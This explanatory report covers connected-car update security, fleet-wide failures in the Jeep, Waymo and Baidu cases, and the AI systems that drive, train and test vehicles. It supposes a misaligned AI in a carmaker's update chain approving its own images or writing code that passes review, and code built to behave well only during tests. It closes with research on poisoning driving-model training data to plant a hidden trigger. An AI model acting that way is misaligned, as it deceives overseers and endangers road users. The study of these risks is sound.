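Recovery is slow even in the milder cases because the carmaker may have to service each car in person, while an attacker can use a program to sign instructions for a million cars. If someone steals the director's keys, the carmaker can use the offline root keys to replace them. But Uptane advises it to consider bringing every vehicle to a dealership, both for a safety inspection and because units that check updates only partially cannot replace keys over the air. If someone steals the carmaker's own keys for the image repository, the carmaker should restore the repository from an offline backup and then update all its vehicles by hand.

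### Checking the designs with mathematics

Designers can miss flaws when they analyze their own system, so other researchers have tested Uptane with formal verification. They describe the system in precise logical terms, and a program searches for any sequence of events that would break its rules. *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024) reports design flaws that earlier studies had missed. Hagen and colleagues counted six new vulnerabilities, in addition to the five already known. The body that maintains Uptane accepted the findings and suggested changes to its documents.

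The table above therefore describes the design as its inventors understood it in 2016, and the real protection was probably somewhat weaker. Protection also depends on how a company builds the system. Hagen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which freeze attacks became possible when an implementation left out a defence such as the check on expiry dates.

Hagen's team, from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars, verified a different design, the Unified Software Update Framework (UniSUF). UniSUF dates from 2021, and one of its designers, Kim Strandberg of Volvo, also co-wrote the verification. The team set out to prove that the design meets its requirements, whereas Lorch and colleagues looked for flaws.

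UniSUF's central system prepares a separate package of keys, certificates and instructions for each vehicle. The software travels separately. The supplier signs it, then the central system encrypts it and signs it again. Control units normally stay locked and open only with keys from the package. The car goes offline during the most critical part of the update, so nobody can interfere from outside while its control units are unlocked.

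The researchers split this process into 14 parts and modeled each one in ProVerif, a program that checks security protocols. The model allowed for any number of vehicles and updates. Many of the rules it checks have the form "if C has happened, then B happened earlier, and A before that". ProVerif also has to confirm that C can happen, because a system that never installed anything would satisfy every rule about installing.

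ProVerif confirmed four of the six requirements:

- An attacker cannot learn the secret keys or the contents of the software.
- The system uses only keys, instructions and software that come unaltered from their proper source.
- Nobody can reuse material from one update in another, for example to bring back an old version.
- The steps happen in the right order.

The researchers proved the other two properties by hand, showing that no material goes through the same step twice within one update and that every update eventually ends in success or an error. The ProVerif checks took about two seconds in total on a laptop.

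These proofs apply to a simplified model with one supplier and a car that has one control unit, where a real car has about 100. All the parties share the correct time, and the car already contains the genuine root certificate on which all the other certificates depend. The attacker can in principle read, block, change and insert messages, but every connection between the parties except one is assumed to be secure. The attacker also starts without any of the private keys.

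Uptane's designers considered how much damage a thief could do with a stolen key, but the Chalmers proofs assume that no key has been stolen. The proofs are good evidence that the design does not leak its keys or mix up its steps. They provide little evidence about whether it would withstand an intruder who already controls part of the carmaker's back end, or an AI system that works there.

### What a signature cannot show

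A signature on an update has the same limit as one on a remote command. It proves which key approved the file, not that the software is safe. If harmful code goes through the proper process, it will pass every check in the car because the hashes match and the signatures are genuine.

The Uptane standard explicitly does not cover malicious code inside a trusted package, or attacks on the build system and other programming tools. The Chalmers model makes a similar assumption, since UniSUF distributes software that has already passed the carmaker's internal tests.

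Signing each step of development would help with part of the problem. The Uptane project suggests combining its system with in-toto, a framework in which the person or program responsible for each step signs a record of what went in and what came out. A signed plan sets out who may carry out each step. If someone altered an image between the build and the test, the records would not match. In February 2023 the Uptane community accepted Scudo, a proposal that describes how to combine the two.

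But in-toto also checks only who did what, so bad brake software can still pass if the programmer who wrote it was authorized to do so. Thresholds have the same weakness. Three keyholders who sign a hash confirm that they mean to release that file, but they can't tell from the hash how the car will brake. Unless at least one of them has examined the software, the second and third signatures protect only against stolen keys.

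In the chain that Uptane describes, the test on reserved vehicles is the step that checks how the software behaves. This test can find faults that appear in the conditions the testers try. It is much less likely to find a fault that appears only in rare conditions, and less likely still if someone wrote the code to behave well during tests. Jeep owners have already received a faulty update from the manufacturer because of an ordinary mistake. Rules such as UN Regulation 156 govern how carmakers manage their updates, but a carmaker with an orderly process can still approve bad code.

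What a compromised or misaligned AI system could do depends on its place in the update chain. If it ran the director, it could choose among approved images. If it held enough of the offline keys, it could approve its own images, though those keys are kept offline so that no program can reach them. If it wrote code for a supplier, it would not need any keys, because people would sign its work. Protection would then depend on code review and testing, which Uptane leaves to the carmaker and its suppliers.

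### The same channel carries repairs

Despite these risks, carmakers have good reason to keep remote updates, because researchers keep finding flaws in cars that are already on the road. In one of Uptane's white papers, Justin Cappos, a New York University computer scientist who helped design Uptane, warns against ignoring updates because "old software is vulnerable software". Without remote updates, fixing each car requires a visit to a workshop or an owner willing to plug in a USB stick, and some owners will do neither.

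Waymo's recalls in November 2026 show how fast a repair can be. Each covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless cars, and Rivers reported that Waymo had already fixed one of the two faults with new software by the time it filed the papers. Waymo runs its whole fleet and can install software when it likes, whereas a maker of private cars has to wait for owners to park, connect and often agree to the installation. Such a maker can still use Uptane's director to immediately stop offering a faulty version to cars that have not yet installed it.

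Cars that have already installed the faulty version are harder to repair, partly because of Uptane's defences. Control units reject software with a lower release counter, so the director cannot instruct them to return to last month's version. The carmaker has to give the old image a new, higher number, which requires the offline keys. Never raising the counter would be easier, but Uptane advises against it because an intruder in the director could then bring back old flaws. Following that advice slows repairs after the carmaker's own mistakes but gives better protection against attackers.

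An attacker can also try to stop a repair from reaching a car. Bitsikas and colleagues showed that someone could block the connection of two Teslas, and Uptane cannot prevent this. If a car stops reporting, or reports old software after the director has sent it an update, the carmaker can at least see that something is wrong and ask the owner to bring the car in.

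## What has happened when one fault hit a whole fleet?

The vehicles usually stopped or lost drive power, often in the middle of traffic. This happened to Jeeps in North America in October 2025, to Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco that December and to Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan in March 2026. There is no sign that anybody attacked these fleets, although Baidu has not published the cause of its failure. The failures are useful evidence of the physical effects central control can have, because they involved real vehicles on public roads.

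Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes many vehicles fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down on any given day. If the breakdowns are independent, about one car fails on a typical day, and a single tow truck is enough. Now suppose the cars fail only together, because of a shared fault that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping all of them on any given day. The long-run average is still one breakdown a day, but the city typically goes almost three years without any and then has 1,000 in one day.

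### An update that cut the power of moving Jeeps

On Friday, October 10, 2025, Jeep released an over-the-air update for the Uconnect system in its 4xe plug-in hybrids. That weekend, owners of Wrangler 4xe models reported error messages, sudden losses of power on the road and cars that would not move (Bell, 2025, *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*).

One owner, Kerry Hollis, told The Stack that his car lost propulsion at low speed near his home, so he could pull over, restart and limp back. Another, Stephen Gutowski, installed the update on Friday night "without really thinking about it". He read other owners' warnings the next morning and tested the car in a parking lot. After about half a mile the accelerator stopped working, and the car would not go back into drive. An angry poster on an owners' forum described Wranglers stopping dead on highways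 at more than 60 miles an hour.

The company explained the fault in its filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). The update changed the telematics unit, which handles the car's data connection, and could disturb its communication with the hybrid control processor, which controls drive power. The processor could then reset itself, and if this happened while the car was moving, the car could lose drive power without warning. The Autopian's *Jeep Recalls 24,238 Wranglers After Bricking Them With An OTA Update* explains that the two parts are linked to support features such as starting the car from an app and planning routes around the remaining electric range.

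The recall covered 24,238 vehicles in the United States and about 1,707 in Canada that may have installed the update. Nobody has published how many lost power. By October 14 the US regulator had received more than 200 complaints and the Canadian regulator had received seven, while the company had 235 customer, field and service records. Even if each came from a different owner, they would cover only about 2 percent of the recalled cars, though some owners surely never reported the problem. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

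Jeep reacted within a day or so. On Saturday a representative on the owners' forum urged people who had not installed the update to keep postponing it. Bell reports that the company cancelled the release and that evening sent out a fix that restored the previous software. Gutowski's car received it on Sunday and then drove normally. The permanent repair took longer. On October 22, the regulator asked for a description of the final remedy in NHTSA's *Loss of Drive Power from Over-The-Air Software Update* (2025). The next day, FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025) told dealers to stop selling the affected cars and said the remedy was still in development.

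Signature checks could not have prevented any of this, because the file came from the manufacturer. The owners' hesitation probably helped more. They had to tap a pop-up before the update would install, so it spread unevenly, and some people read the warnings in time. But the fix installed without a pop-up. At least in these cars, then, the manufacturer chose whether to ask for the owner's consent, and whoever controls the back end might be able to skip that step.

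Similar faults had occurred before the Jeep case. The Autopian notes that updates had disabled some Rivian and Lucid cars two years earlier, and that an update from the radio company SiriusXM had made the displays in certain Audis restart in a loop.

### A blackout and a queue in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Their software already had a rule to treat junctions with dark signals as four-way stops. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

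Sometimes, though, a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to cross, and waited for the reply. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. They caused no notable trouble during the first hours of the blackout, but at about 5 p.m. the cars began to send far more requests than usual. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

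Even a modest excess of requests can cause long waits. If staff can answer 60 requests a minute and cars send 70, then after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting, and the latest one will wait more than three minutes. These numbers are invented, since Waymo has not published the real ones. The waiting cars also slow the traffic around them, which can lead to more requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could produce "spiraling delays" beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff then have to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if their software treats each car as a separate problem.

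Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", which seems a fair description of the main problem. The cars stopped and requested help in uncertain situations, as their designers intended, but the company had not prepared for hundreds of them to do so on the same evening.

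Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, under a definition that covers cars unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported at least 63 retrievals. It also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this confuses stops with cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. Waymo says that some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic signals, and that the count could include cars waiting in ordinary congestion.

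*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences for the city. A disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another robotaxi blocked a fire crew heading for a burning building near Grant Avenue. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo at about 2:20 p.m. to make room for more engines. That was well before the queue of requests built up, so the backlog did not cause all of the trouble. Stopped Waymos also blocked the city's public transport vehicles at least seven times, in one case for 41 minutes.

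Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times to try to get the cars moved. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the dispatchers were handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than usual. The hotline, like the remote assistants, had enough staff for a normal day, and the blackout overwhelmed both at once.

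The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending service stops new rides but doesn't remove the cars already on the street. San Francisco's agencies acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effect of the robotaxis from that of the blackout. They think their records undercount the incidents because staff were busy with the emergency. Waymo blames the dark traffic lights for most of the gridlock. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since the city wanted stricter rules and Waymo did not.

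Waymo now alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. This should shorten the queue, but it gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake and lets one central setting change how every car in the region treats a dark junction.

Waymo apologised at a city hearing on March 2, 2026. It declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders cannot estimate how large an emergency its current staff could handle. In May, Waymo gave the state regulator more information about protecting riders during disruptions, after the regulator's staff requested it (CPUC, 2026).

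San Francisco expects to face a worse emergency than the blackout one day. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed out that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could be a hazard in an earthquake, flood or fire. In its filing, the city cites the fires that followed the 1906 earthquake and asks that operators' emergency plans grow with their fleets.

### A hundred cars in Wuhan

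At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a briefing early the next morning, the police said they suspected a system failure but were still investigating the cause. They reported no injuries.

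The best-known figure came from a traffic officer rather than that briefing. In a video published by the news outlet The Paper, the officer said the failure had affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The officer added that passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead.

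*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports the account of one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road. The app still showed the trip as active, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The car moved off the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. The 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Videos from that night showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars.

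Most of what the press has reported about the cause is inference. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had probably lost communication with the back end, and that a failure of the driving software was less likely. Lu's experience fits this, because his car could evidently still drive. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an industry source suggested to The Paper that an unexpected event had triggered the cars' safety self-check. The two explanations are compatible, since losing the connection could be such an event. But FintecDaily also relays the account of a passenger who received conflicting explanations from the company. The passenger's screen reported a fault in the driving system, while the customer service agent blamed the network.

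Baidu did not answer Reuters' request for comment, and by early September it had still not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed, FintecDaily reports. The public therefore does not know whether the failure began with a server, an update, a mobile network or an intruder. If Zhu is right, the cars stopped because they lost something they depended on, and nobody had to send them a harmful command. That weakness is relevant to China's new standard on driving without a connection.

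In late April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles after the Baidu outage, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). They said that three government agencies had called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own operations. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* adds that companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new trials or expand to more cities, and that Baidu's service in Wuhan was suspended. Reuters could not verify the report.

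If Bloomberg's sources were correct, a failure at one company, on one evening in one city, held back the whole national industry for months. Robotaxi permits were in force again by July 23, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). In August, users in Wuhan posted that they could again book Apollo Go cars in some outer districts, but not in the busy centre. FintecDaily, which collected these posts, also noticed a change that month in the service's terms, under which passengers now accept a list of known risks that includes network failures, power cuts and hacking.

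### One driving fault in every Waymo

A fleet can also share a mistake in how it drives. Waymo recalled all its cars in November 2026 because they handled closed freeway lanes poorly. Few of the cars had ever encountered such a closure, but any of the others might have made the same mistake, whereas one human driver's misjudgment is little evidence of how other people will drive. Waymo then withdrew its cars from freeways nationwide, its second such withdrawal that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

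The same article contains a strong argument for fleets with shared software. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is Waymo's own, but the difference is large. Central control probably explains part of it, because engineers who learn from one car's mistake can correct every car.

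A good crash record, however, is little evidence about common-mode failures. Crash statistics do not include a robotaxi that blocks a junction or the ambulance waiting behind it, and they average over millions of ordinary miles. Someone who spent a year watching the imaginary fleet of 1,000 cars described at the start of this section would probably see no failures and might conclude that the cars were extremely reliable. Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers on most days and still cause more disruption on a few.

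### How many stopped cars would block a city?

Before any of these accidents, physicists at Georgia Tech and the company Multiscale Systems tried to calculate what would happen to traffic if hackers disabled many connected cars at once. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) covers only the traffic, not how the hackers might get in.

They first simulated a straight three-lane road, with drivers who kept their distance and changed lanes according to standard traffic models. After 100 seconds, a randomly chosen share of the cars stopped dead, and the others tried to get round them. Traffic came to a complete halt in about 85 percent of the simulations and crept on in the rest. The 85 percent is not a forecast, because the share of disabled cars ranged from none to all. More importantly, there was hardly anything between the two outcomes.

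In an ordinary jam, cars pile up behind an obstacle and traffic slows gradually. Here the road closed at once, as soon as disabled cars happened to stand side by side across all the lanes. Physicists call this percolation, the point at which scattered obstacles join into an unbroken barrier. It depends on where the disabled cars are, and hardly at all on how many other cars are on the road. The researchers derived a formula for the probability *P* that a road is blocked:

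$$P = 1 - \left[1 - \left(\frac{s}{L}\left(2 - \frac{s}{L}\right)\right)^{\ell-1}\right]^{(L\rho)^{\ell}}$$

Here *L* is the length of the road, *ℓ* the number of lanes and *ρ* the number of disabled cars per kilometre in each lane. The distance *s* is 14 metres, twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic. If two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes are less than *s* apart, a third car cannot weave between them.

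If six cars are disabled in each lane of a one-kilometre stretch of two-lane road, there are 36 ways to pair a car in one lane with a car in the other. Each pair has about a 2.8 percent chance of standing close enough together to block the road, so the chance that at least one pair blocks it is about 64 percent. In bumper-to-bumper traffic, these 12 cars would be fewer than 5 percent of those on the road. With 12 disabled cars in each lane, there are 144 pairs, and the chance of a blockage rises to about 98 percent. With six disabled cars in each lane, adding a third lane lowers the chance from about 64 percent to about 15 percent.

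The formula closely matched the simulations and the recorded positions of real cars in US Department of Transportation data. Vivek and colleagues then applied it to a street map of Manhattan, closing each street at random with the probability the formula gave for its length and number of lanes. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, the map broke into separate pieces of similar size, and people in one piece could no longer drive to hospitals or fire stations in another. That is about 10 percent of the cars Manhattan's streets can hold, or 30 percent of those on the road in moderate traffic.

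Georgia Tech's announcement *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) reports that stalling 20 percent of cars at rush hour would freeze traffic completely, and that stalling 10 percent would be enough to keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly. Each of the four largest makes accounts for around 10 percent of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues therefore estimated that disabling one of these makes at rush hour would have a more than 40 percent chance of breaking up Manhattan's street network. They assumed, in effect, that every car of that make was connected and would stop at the same moment.

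The study's model leaves out several things that would make an attack worse, including traffic spilling from blocked streets into open ones, people panicking or walking in the road, and hackers choosing which cars to stop. Peter Yunker, one of the study's leaders, therefore expected that fewer cars would be enough in reality, and fewer still in cities without Manhattan's regular grid. But the model also leaves out things that would help, including disabled cars restarting, drivers rolling to the kerb, and people towing or pushing cars out of the way. In the real cases, Hollis pulled over in his Jeep, and most of the stopped Waymos drove on by themselves. The researchers did not estimate how likely such an attack was, but they recommended splitting up the networks that control cars.

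The San Francisco blackout allows a rough comparison with the model. In the model, 2,500 disabled cars scattered across Manhattan were too few to break up the city's street network, although in one simulation they blocked more than 70 percent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. Waymo had about a third as many cars in the blackout area, and most of their stops were temporary. As the model would suggest, there was serious trouble in particular streets, but traffic did not stop across the city. A fault in a large manufacturer's private cars could be worse, because the manufacturer has far more cars in any city than a robotaxi company does.

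### When stopping becomes the hazard

Researchers who broke into carmakers' back ends could unlock and start cars, but could not steer or brake them. The accidents suggest that attackers could cause harm without that control, because cars that stood still delayed an ambulance and trapped passengers in fast traffic.

A single car that cannot interpret the road ahead should usually stop. A stationary car cannot run anyone over, other drivers can go round it, and help will soon arrive. But when hundreds of cars stop together, other drivers may have no way round, and responders have hundreds of calls to answer. The harm also grows faster than the number of cars, because two stopped cars can block a two-lane road, and doubling the number of stopped cars creates about four times as many possible pairs.

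Where a car stops matters a great deal. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached such a condition. He would arguably class its software as level 3, which relies on a human as a fallback, rather than level 4, which does not. Zhu likewise told Wang that the cars in Wuhan should have been able to pull over.

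However, a car that pulls over has to drive a little further without help when its software is uncertain or has lost its connection. A rule that made every car keep going would carry its own common-mode risk. Waymo's cars got into trouble on the freeways by driving on when they should have held back.

An operator that discovers a dangerous fault during rush hour has the same difficulty. It can order every car to stop at once, but that may block the streets for ambulances. When Waymo suspended its service in San Francisco, it told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

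## Which AI systems already influence what vehicles do?

The driving models in robotaxis have the most direct influence, because they steer and brake with nobody at the wheel. Some private cars use similar models while a driver watches the road. Language models now answer drivers' questions from the dashboard, and other AI systems help train and test driving software before it reaches the cars. AI may also help run fleets day to day, but its authority there is harder to determine.

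### The driving model

A driving model turns sensor readings into a path for the car to follow. Early self-driving cars divided this job among many small programs. One might detect pedestrians, for example, while another detected when a light turned green. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that so many separate programs become impossible to maintain in a large service, and that the company moved to fewer, larger models. A pure end-to-end system goes further, using a single neural network to turn raw camera images into steering commands.

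Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design somewhere in between. One part of the model combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) into a description of the scene. Some of this description is a list of objects and road features that other software can check, and the rest is strings of numbers that mean little to a person. A second part, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual sights in the camera images. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, this part can prompt the car to turn round or take another route, even if the next lane is clear. It is too slow to control the car from moment to moment, so it only supplies hints. A third part uses the scene description and these hints to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path.

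Waymo's full model is too big to run in a car, so the company trains a smaller model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. The cars run the smaller model. Training produces weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds to sensor data. Copying weights takes almost no effort, whereas a different network for each car would need its own training and safety tests. Each copy steers only one car, but any flaw in the weights is in every car that uses them.

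US recall reports give some idea of how uniform Waymo's fleet is. A 2026 report published by NHTSA lists 3,871 Waymo vehicles and estimates that 100 percent of them have the defect. In a recall for a badly made bolt, often only some of the cars have a bad one. The report concerns the whole automated driving system, which contains ordinary code as well as weights, so the fault was not necessarily in the weights. The cars are also not all identical. Another 2026 recall in NHTSA's records covered 3,791 vehicles with two generations of the system, and Waymo's two posts do not give the number of model versions on the road at once.

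A company can quickly replace the driving software in its vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo updated the software in every affected vehicle between November 5 and 17, 2025. The old version had put too much weight on keeping out of other vehicles' way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions resulting from this behaviour.

### What checks the path

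In a Waymo, a separate validation layer checks every path that the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. It blocks any path that violates either or risks a collision. Waymo calls this layer independent and describes it as a "hard backstop".

The validation layer itself uses some AI. According to Waymo, the part of the driving model that generates the path also produces signals for validating it, so the check is less independent than its name suggests. If the layer relied on the model's description of the scene, it would miss whatever the model had missed. The two posts do not explain how much of the scene the layer interprets independently of the model, so outsiders cannot judge how well it would catch the model's errors.

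Nvidia's system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end AI for the core driving and runs what Nvidia calls a classical safety stack in parallel. Classical software follows rules written by engineers. It handles unusual scenes less well than a neural network does, but it tends to make different mistakes, which makes it useful as a check on the network.

An attentive driver can overrule the model in the CLA, although people find it hard to stay alert when a car nearly always drives well. Electrek reported that the system would launch as "Level 2+" driver assistance and compared it with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which requires the driver's attention at all times. Electrek's impression was that the companies want to move towards level 4, which would remove the driver as a check. It also described the CLA as the first production car with Nvidia's complete driving system. If other carmakers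 adopt it, cars from competing manufacturers could run one supplier's weights.

Waymo argues that its layered design is safer than its competitors' approach. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its in-car software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models hallucinate, or make confident errors. He also said that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems adds risk. Thirumalai has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is reasonable, since engineers can inspect a list of detected objects more easily than the inside of a network.

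Waymo's record shows the limits of such checks. In August 2026 Waymo gave a police officer directing traffic by hand as an example of a scene that its Gemini-trained component helps the car to understand. Three months later the company recalled its whole fleet because of two faults. Rivers reports that one was that the cars did not stay stopped when police signalled them to. The other was the trouble with closed freeway lanes. Neither the language-trained component nor the validation layer had reliably prevented these mistakes. A path into an empty closed lane is physically possible and may not lead towards any obstacle, so a collision check could easily let it through.

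### Assistants in the dashboard

Several carmakers now offer a voice assistant built on a large language model. In June 2026, Google began installing Gemini in cars that run Android Automotive, an operating system built into the car, according to Ubergizmo's *Gemini AI Officially Rolls Out To Android Automotive* (2026). *Google Puts Gemini AI In The Passenger Seat To Co-Pilot Android Auto* (Leong, 2026) reports that in October Google extended a feature called Personal Intelligence to cars with its software built in and to Android Auto, which runs on the driver's phone and uses the car's screen.

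General Motors began offering Gemini in 2026 and is also developing its own assistant. In August, Walford (2026) reported in *GM to Build It’s Own AI in-Dash Assistant* that GM planned to launch its assistant later that year and keep Gemini alongside it.

A language model produces text, so it acts on a car by writing a request that names a function, such as setting the cabin temperature. Ordinary software then carries out the request or refuses it. Whoever writes the list of permitted functions therefore decides what the assistant can do to the car. An assistant that can only play music and look up restaurants has almost no physical power, however capable it is. Such a list can also include much more powerful functions, as Tesla's commands for outside developers do with starting the car and capping its top speed.

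The functions an assistant can call cannot be determined from its launch alone, and they may differ between makes and models that use the same Gemini. GM describes its assistant as natively integrated into the vehicle. This suggests a closer connection to the car's controls than a general-purpose assistant would have, but the phrase could also refer to a harmless function such as reading the fuel gauge. To judge any of these products, an outsider would need a list of the functions the assistant can call in each car model and the conditions under which each one works.

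The conditions matter because a language model's safety training is a poor substitute for them. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that this training mainly filters harmful text. A request can contain no harmful language and still lead to a dangerous movement. The survey recommends a separate check of each proposed action against physical limits. Tesla's rule that some remote commands work only in a parked car is a simple check of this kind.

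The driver is another check, at least on actions they would notice. A conversation with an assistant normally affects one car. But large language models usually run on the provider's servers, and the same model can serve many cars of different makes, so a single change to Gemini could alter how the assistant behaves in every car that uses it.

### AI that trains and tests other AI

Some of the AI systems with the widest influence on what cars do never send them commands. Waymo, for example, adapts the same underlying model into one version that drives, another that simulates traffic, and a third, called the Critic, that assesses the driving.

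The simulator lets Waymo test situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage on a road. In Waymo's closed-loop simulations, other vehicles react to the simulated car, so a driver behind it will brake if it brakes, whereas traffic in a replayed recording always moves as it did originally. Waymo (2026) introduced a model that generates the camera and lidar images for such tests. One demonstration begins with a real event and continues with artificial images as the car avoids a vehicle coming the wrong way.

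The Critic examines the millions of miles that Waymo's cars drive each week, as well as tens of billions of simulated miles, which is more driving than people could watch. When the Critic flags a mistake, Waymo generates better ways to handle the situation and trains the model on them. Waymo then tests the retrained model in the simulator, where the Critic checks whether the correction worked. Waymo says it puts a new version in its cars only after its safety process, which combines measurements with the judgment of human experts, has found no unreasonable risk.

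People therefore approve each release, but largely on evidence that AI has selected and scored. A mistake by the Critic could affect every car that receives the next version. Waymo warned in a 2026 post that without a good Critic, the driving model would risk "grading its own homework". Yet the Critic, the simulator and the driving model are all built on the same underlying model. If the underlying model misinterprets some kind of scene, the driving model may handle it badly, the simulator may reproduce it inaccurately, and the Critic may fail to flag the error.

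Waymo trains the three versions for different tasks, which should make their errors less alike. Evidence also comes from people outside the loop, such as passengers, residents and the police. The 12 citations that preceded the 2025 recall did not depend on the Critic. But this evidence arrives only after the cars have made the mistake on public roads.

Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers to train its driving model, but it now has far more driverless miles than human-driven ones. It uses software to label much of the new data. The model increasingly learns from its own earlier driving, after other models have sorted and corrected the data.

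Neither of Waymo's posts gives a figure for how much of its code AI writes or reviews. A figure from any single company would cover only part of a car, because suppliers write most of the software for the control units. It would also be a poor measure of danger unless it separated code for the brakes from code for the seat heaters and showed how much of the code a person had read before release.

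### AI in daily operations

A fleet operator has to decide which car collects which passenger, notice when a car needs repair and help cars that are stuck. Feng and colleagues place much of this work in a single cloud layer above the vehicles, together with detailed maps, shared models, fleet data and over-the-air updates. The layer is a way of organising the subject, and a single program doesn't necessarily run everything in it.

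Mapping is the clearest example of AI in this layer. Waymo uses AI to keep its cars' maps up to date. The maps help when visibility is poor or a junction is complicated, and they free up the car's computer to process whatever is new. A wrong map could mislead every car that drives through the area. The map is only one of several inputs, though, so data from a car's sensors can contradict it.

Operators can also change how the whole fleet behaves without waiting for a permanent software repair. In one of its 2026 recalls, Waymo made what NHTSA calls "operational changes" on April 20 as an interim remedy, and all 3,791 affected vehicles received it. Waymo's setting for blacked-out regions is another such control. An AI system could operate controls like these, but neither the recall report nor Waymo's account of the blackout indicates that one does.

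Waymo's two posts about its AI do not mention its use in dispatch, diagnostics or remote assistance. Both posts are about driving, so this is only weak evidence that the AI is not used for those jobs. Its authority would depend on the job. A dispatch program chooses where and when a car goes, but the car's own software decides how to get there and can refuse to drive into an obstacle. A diagnostic program might only recommend repairs, which has no effect until someone acts on the recommendation, or it might be able to withdraw cars from service by itself.

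Remote assistance involves more judgment. A program that replaced Waymo's staff could answer hundreds of waiting cars at the same time, even if it had no more power over each car than they have. If it misjudged a certain kind of junction, it would give all of those cars the same bad advice, whereas human staff don't all make the same mistake at once. Waymo does not disclose its staffing levels, so outsiders cannot use them to work out how much of this job software already does.

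### Experiments with tampered driving models

An outsider might be able to influence a fleet through its driving model without breaking into any cars. Researchers have shown that changes to the training data can leave a backdoor in a model, a hidden flaw that stays dormant until a particular sight, called the trigger, appears. Two recent experiments measured how well this works, though neither used a real vehicle or a commercial driving system.

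In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) studied an open-source system with two parts. The first predicts from camera images how the scene ahead will develop, and the second plans a path based on that prediction. They tampered with 5 percent of the video clips used to train the first part, so that it learned to predict that one kind of oncoming delivery rider would disappear. They did not alter the second part's training data.

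When this rider appeared, the tampered system usually predicted a clear road and planned to drive on. It made both errors in 86.2 percent of cases, compared with 12.5 percent for an untampered version. With half as much tampering, it still made both errors in 70 percent of cases. The planning part had learned only from correct examples, but it acted on the false prediction that the road was clear.

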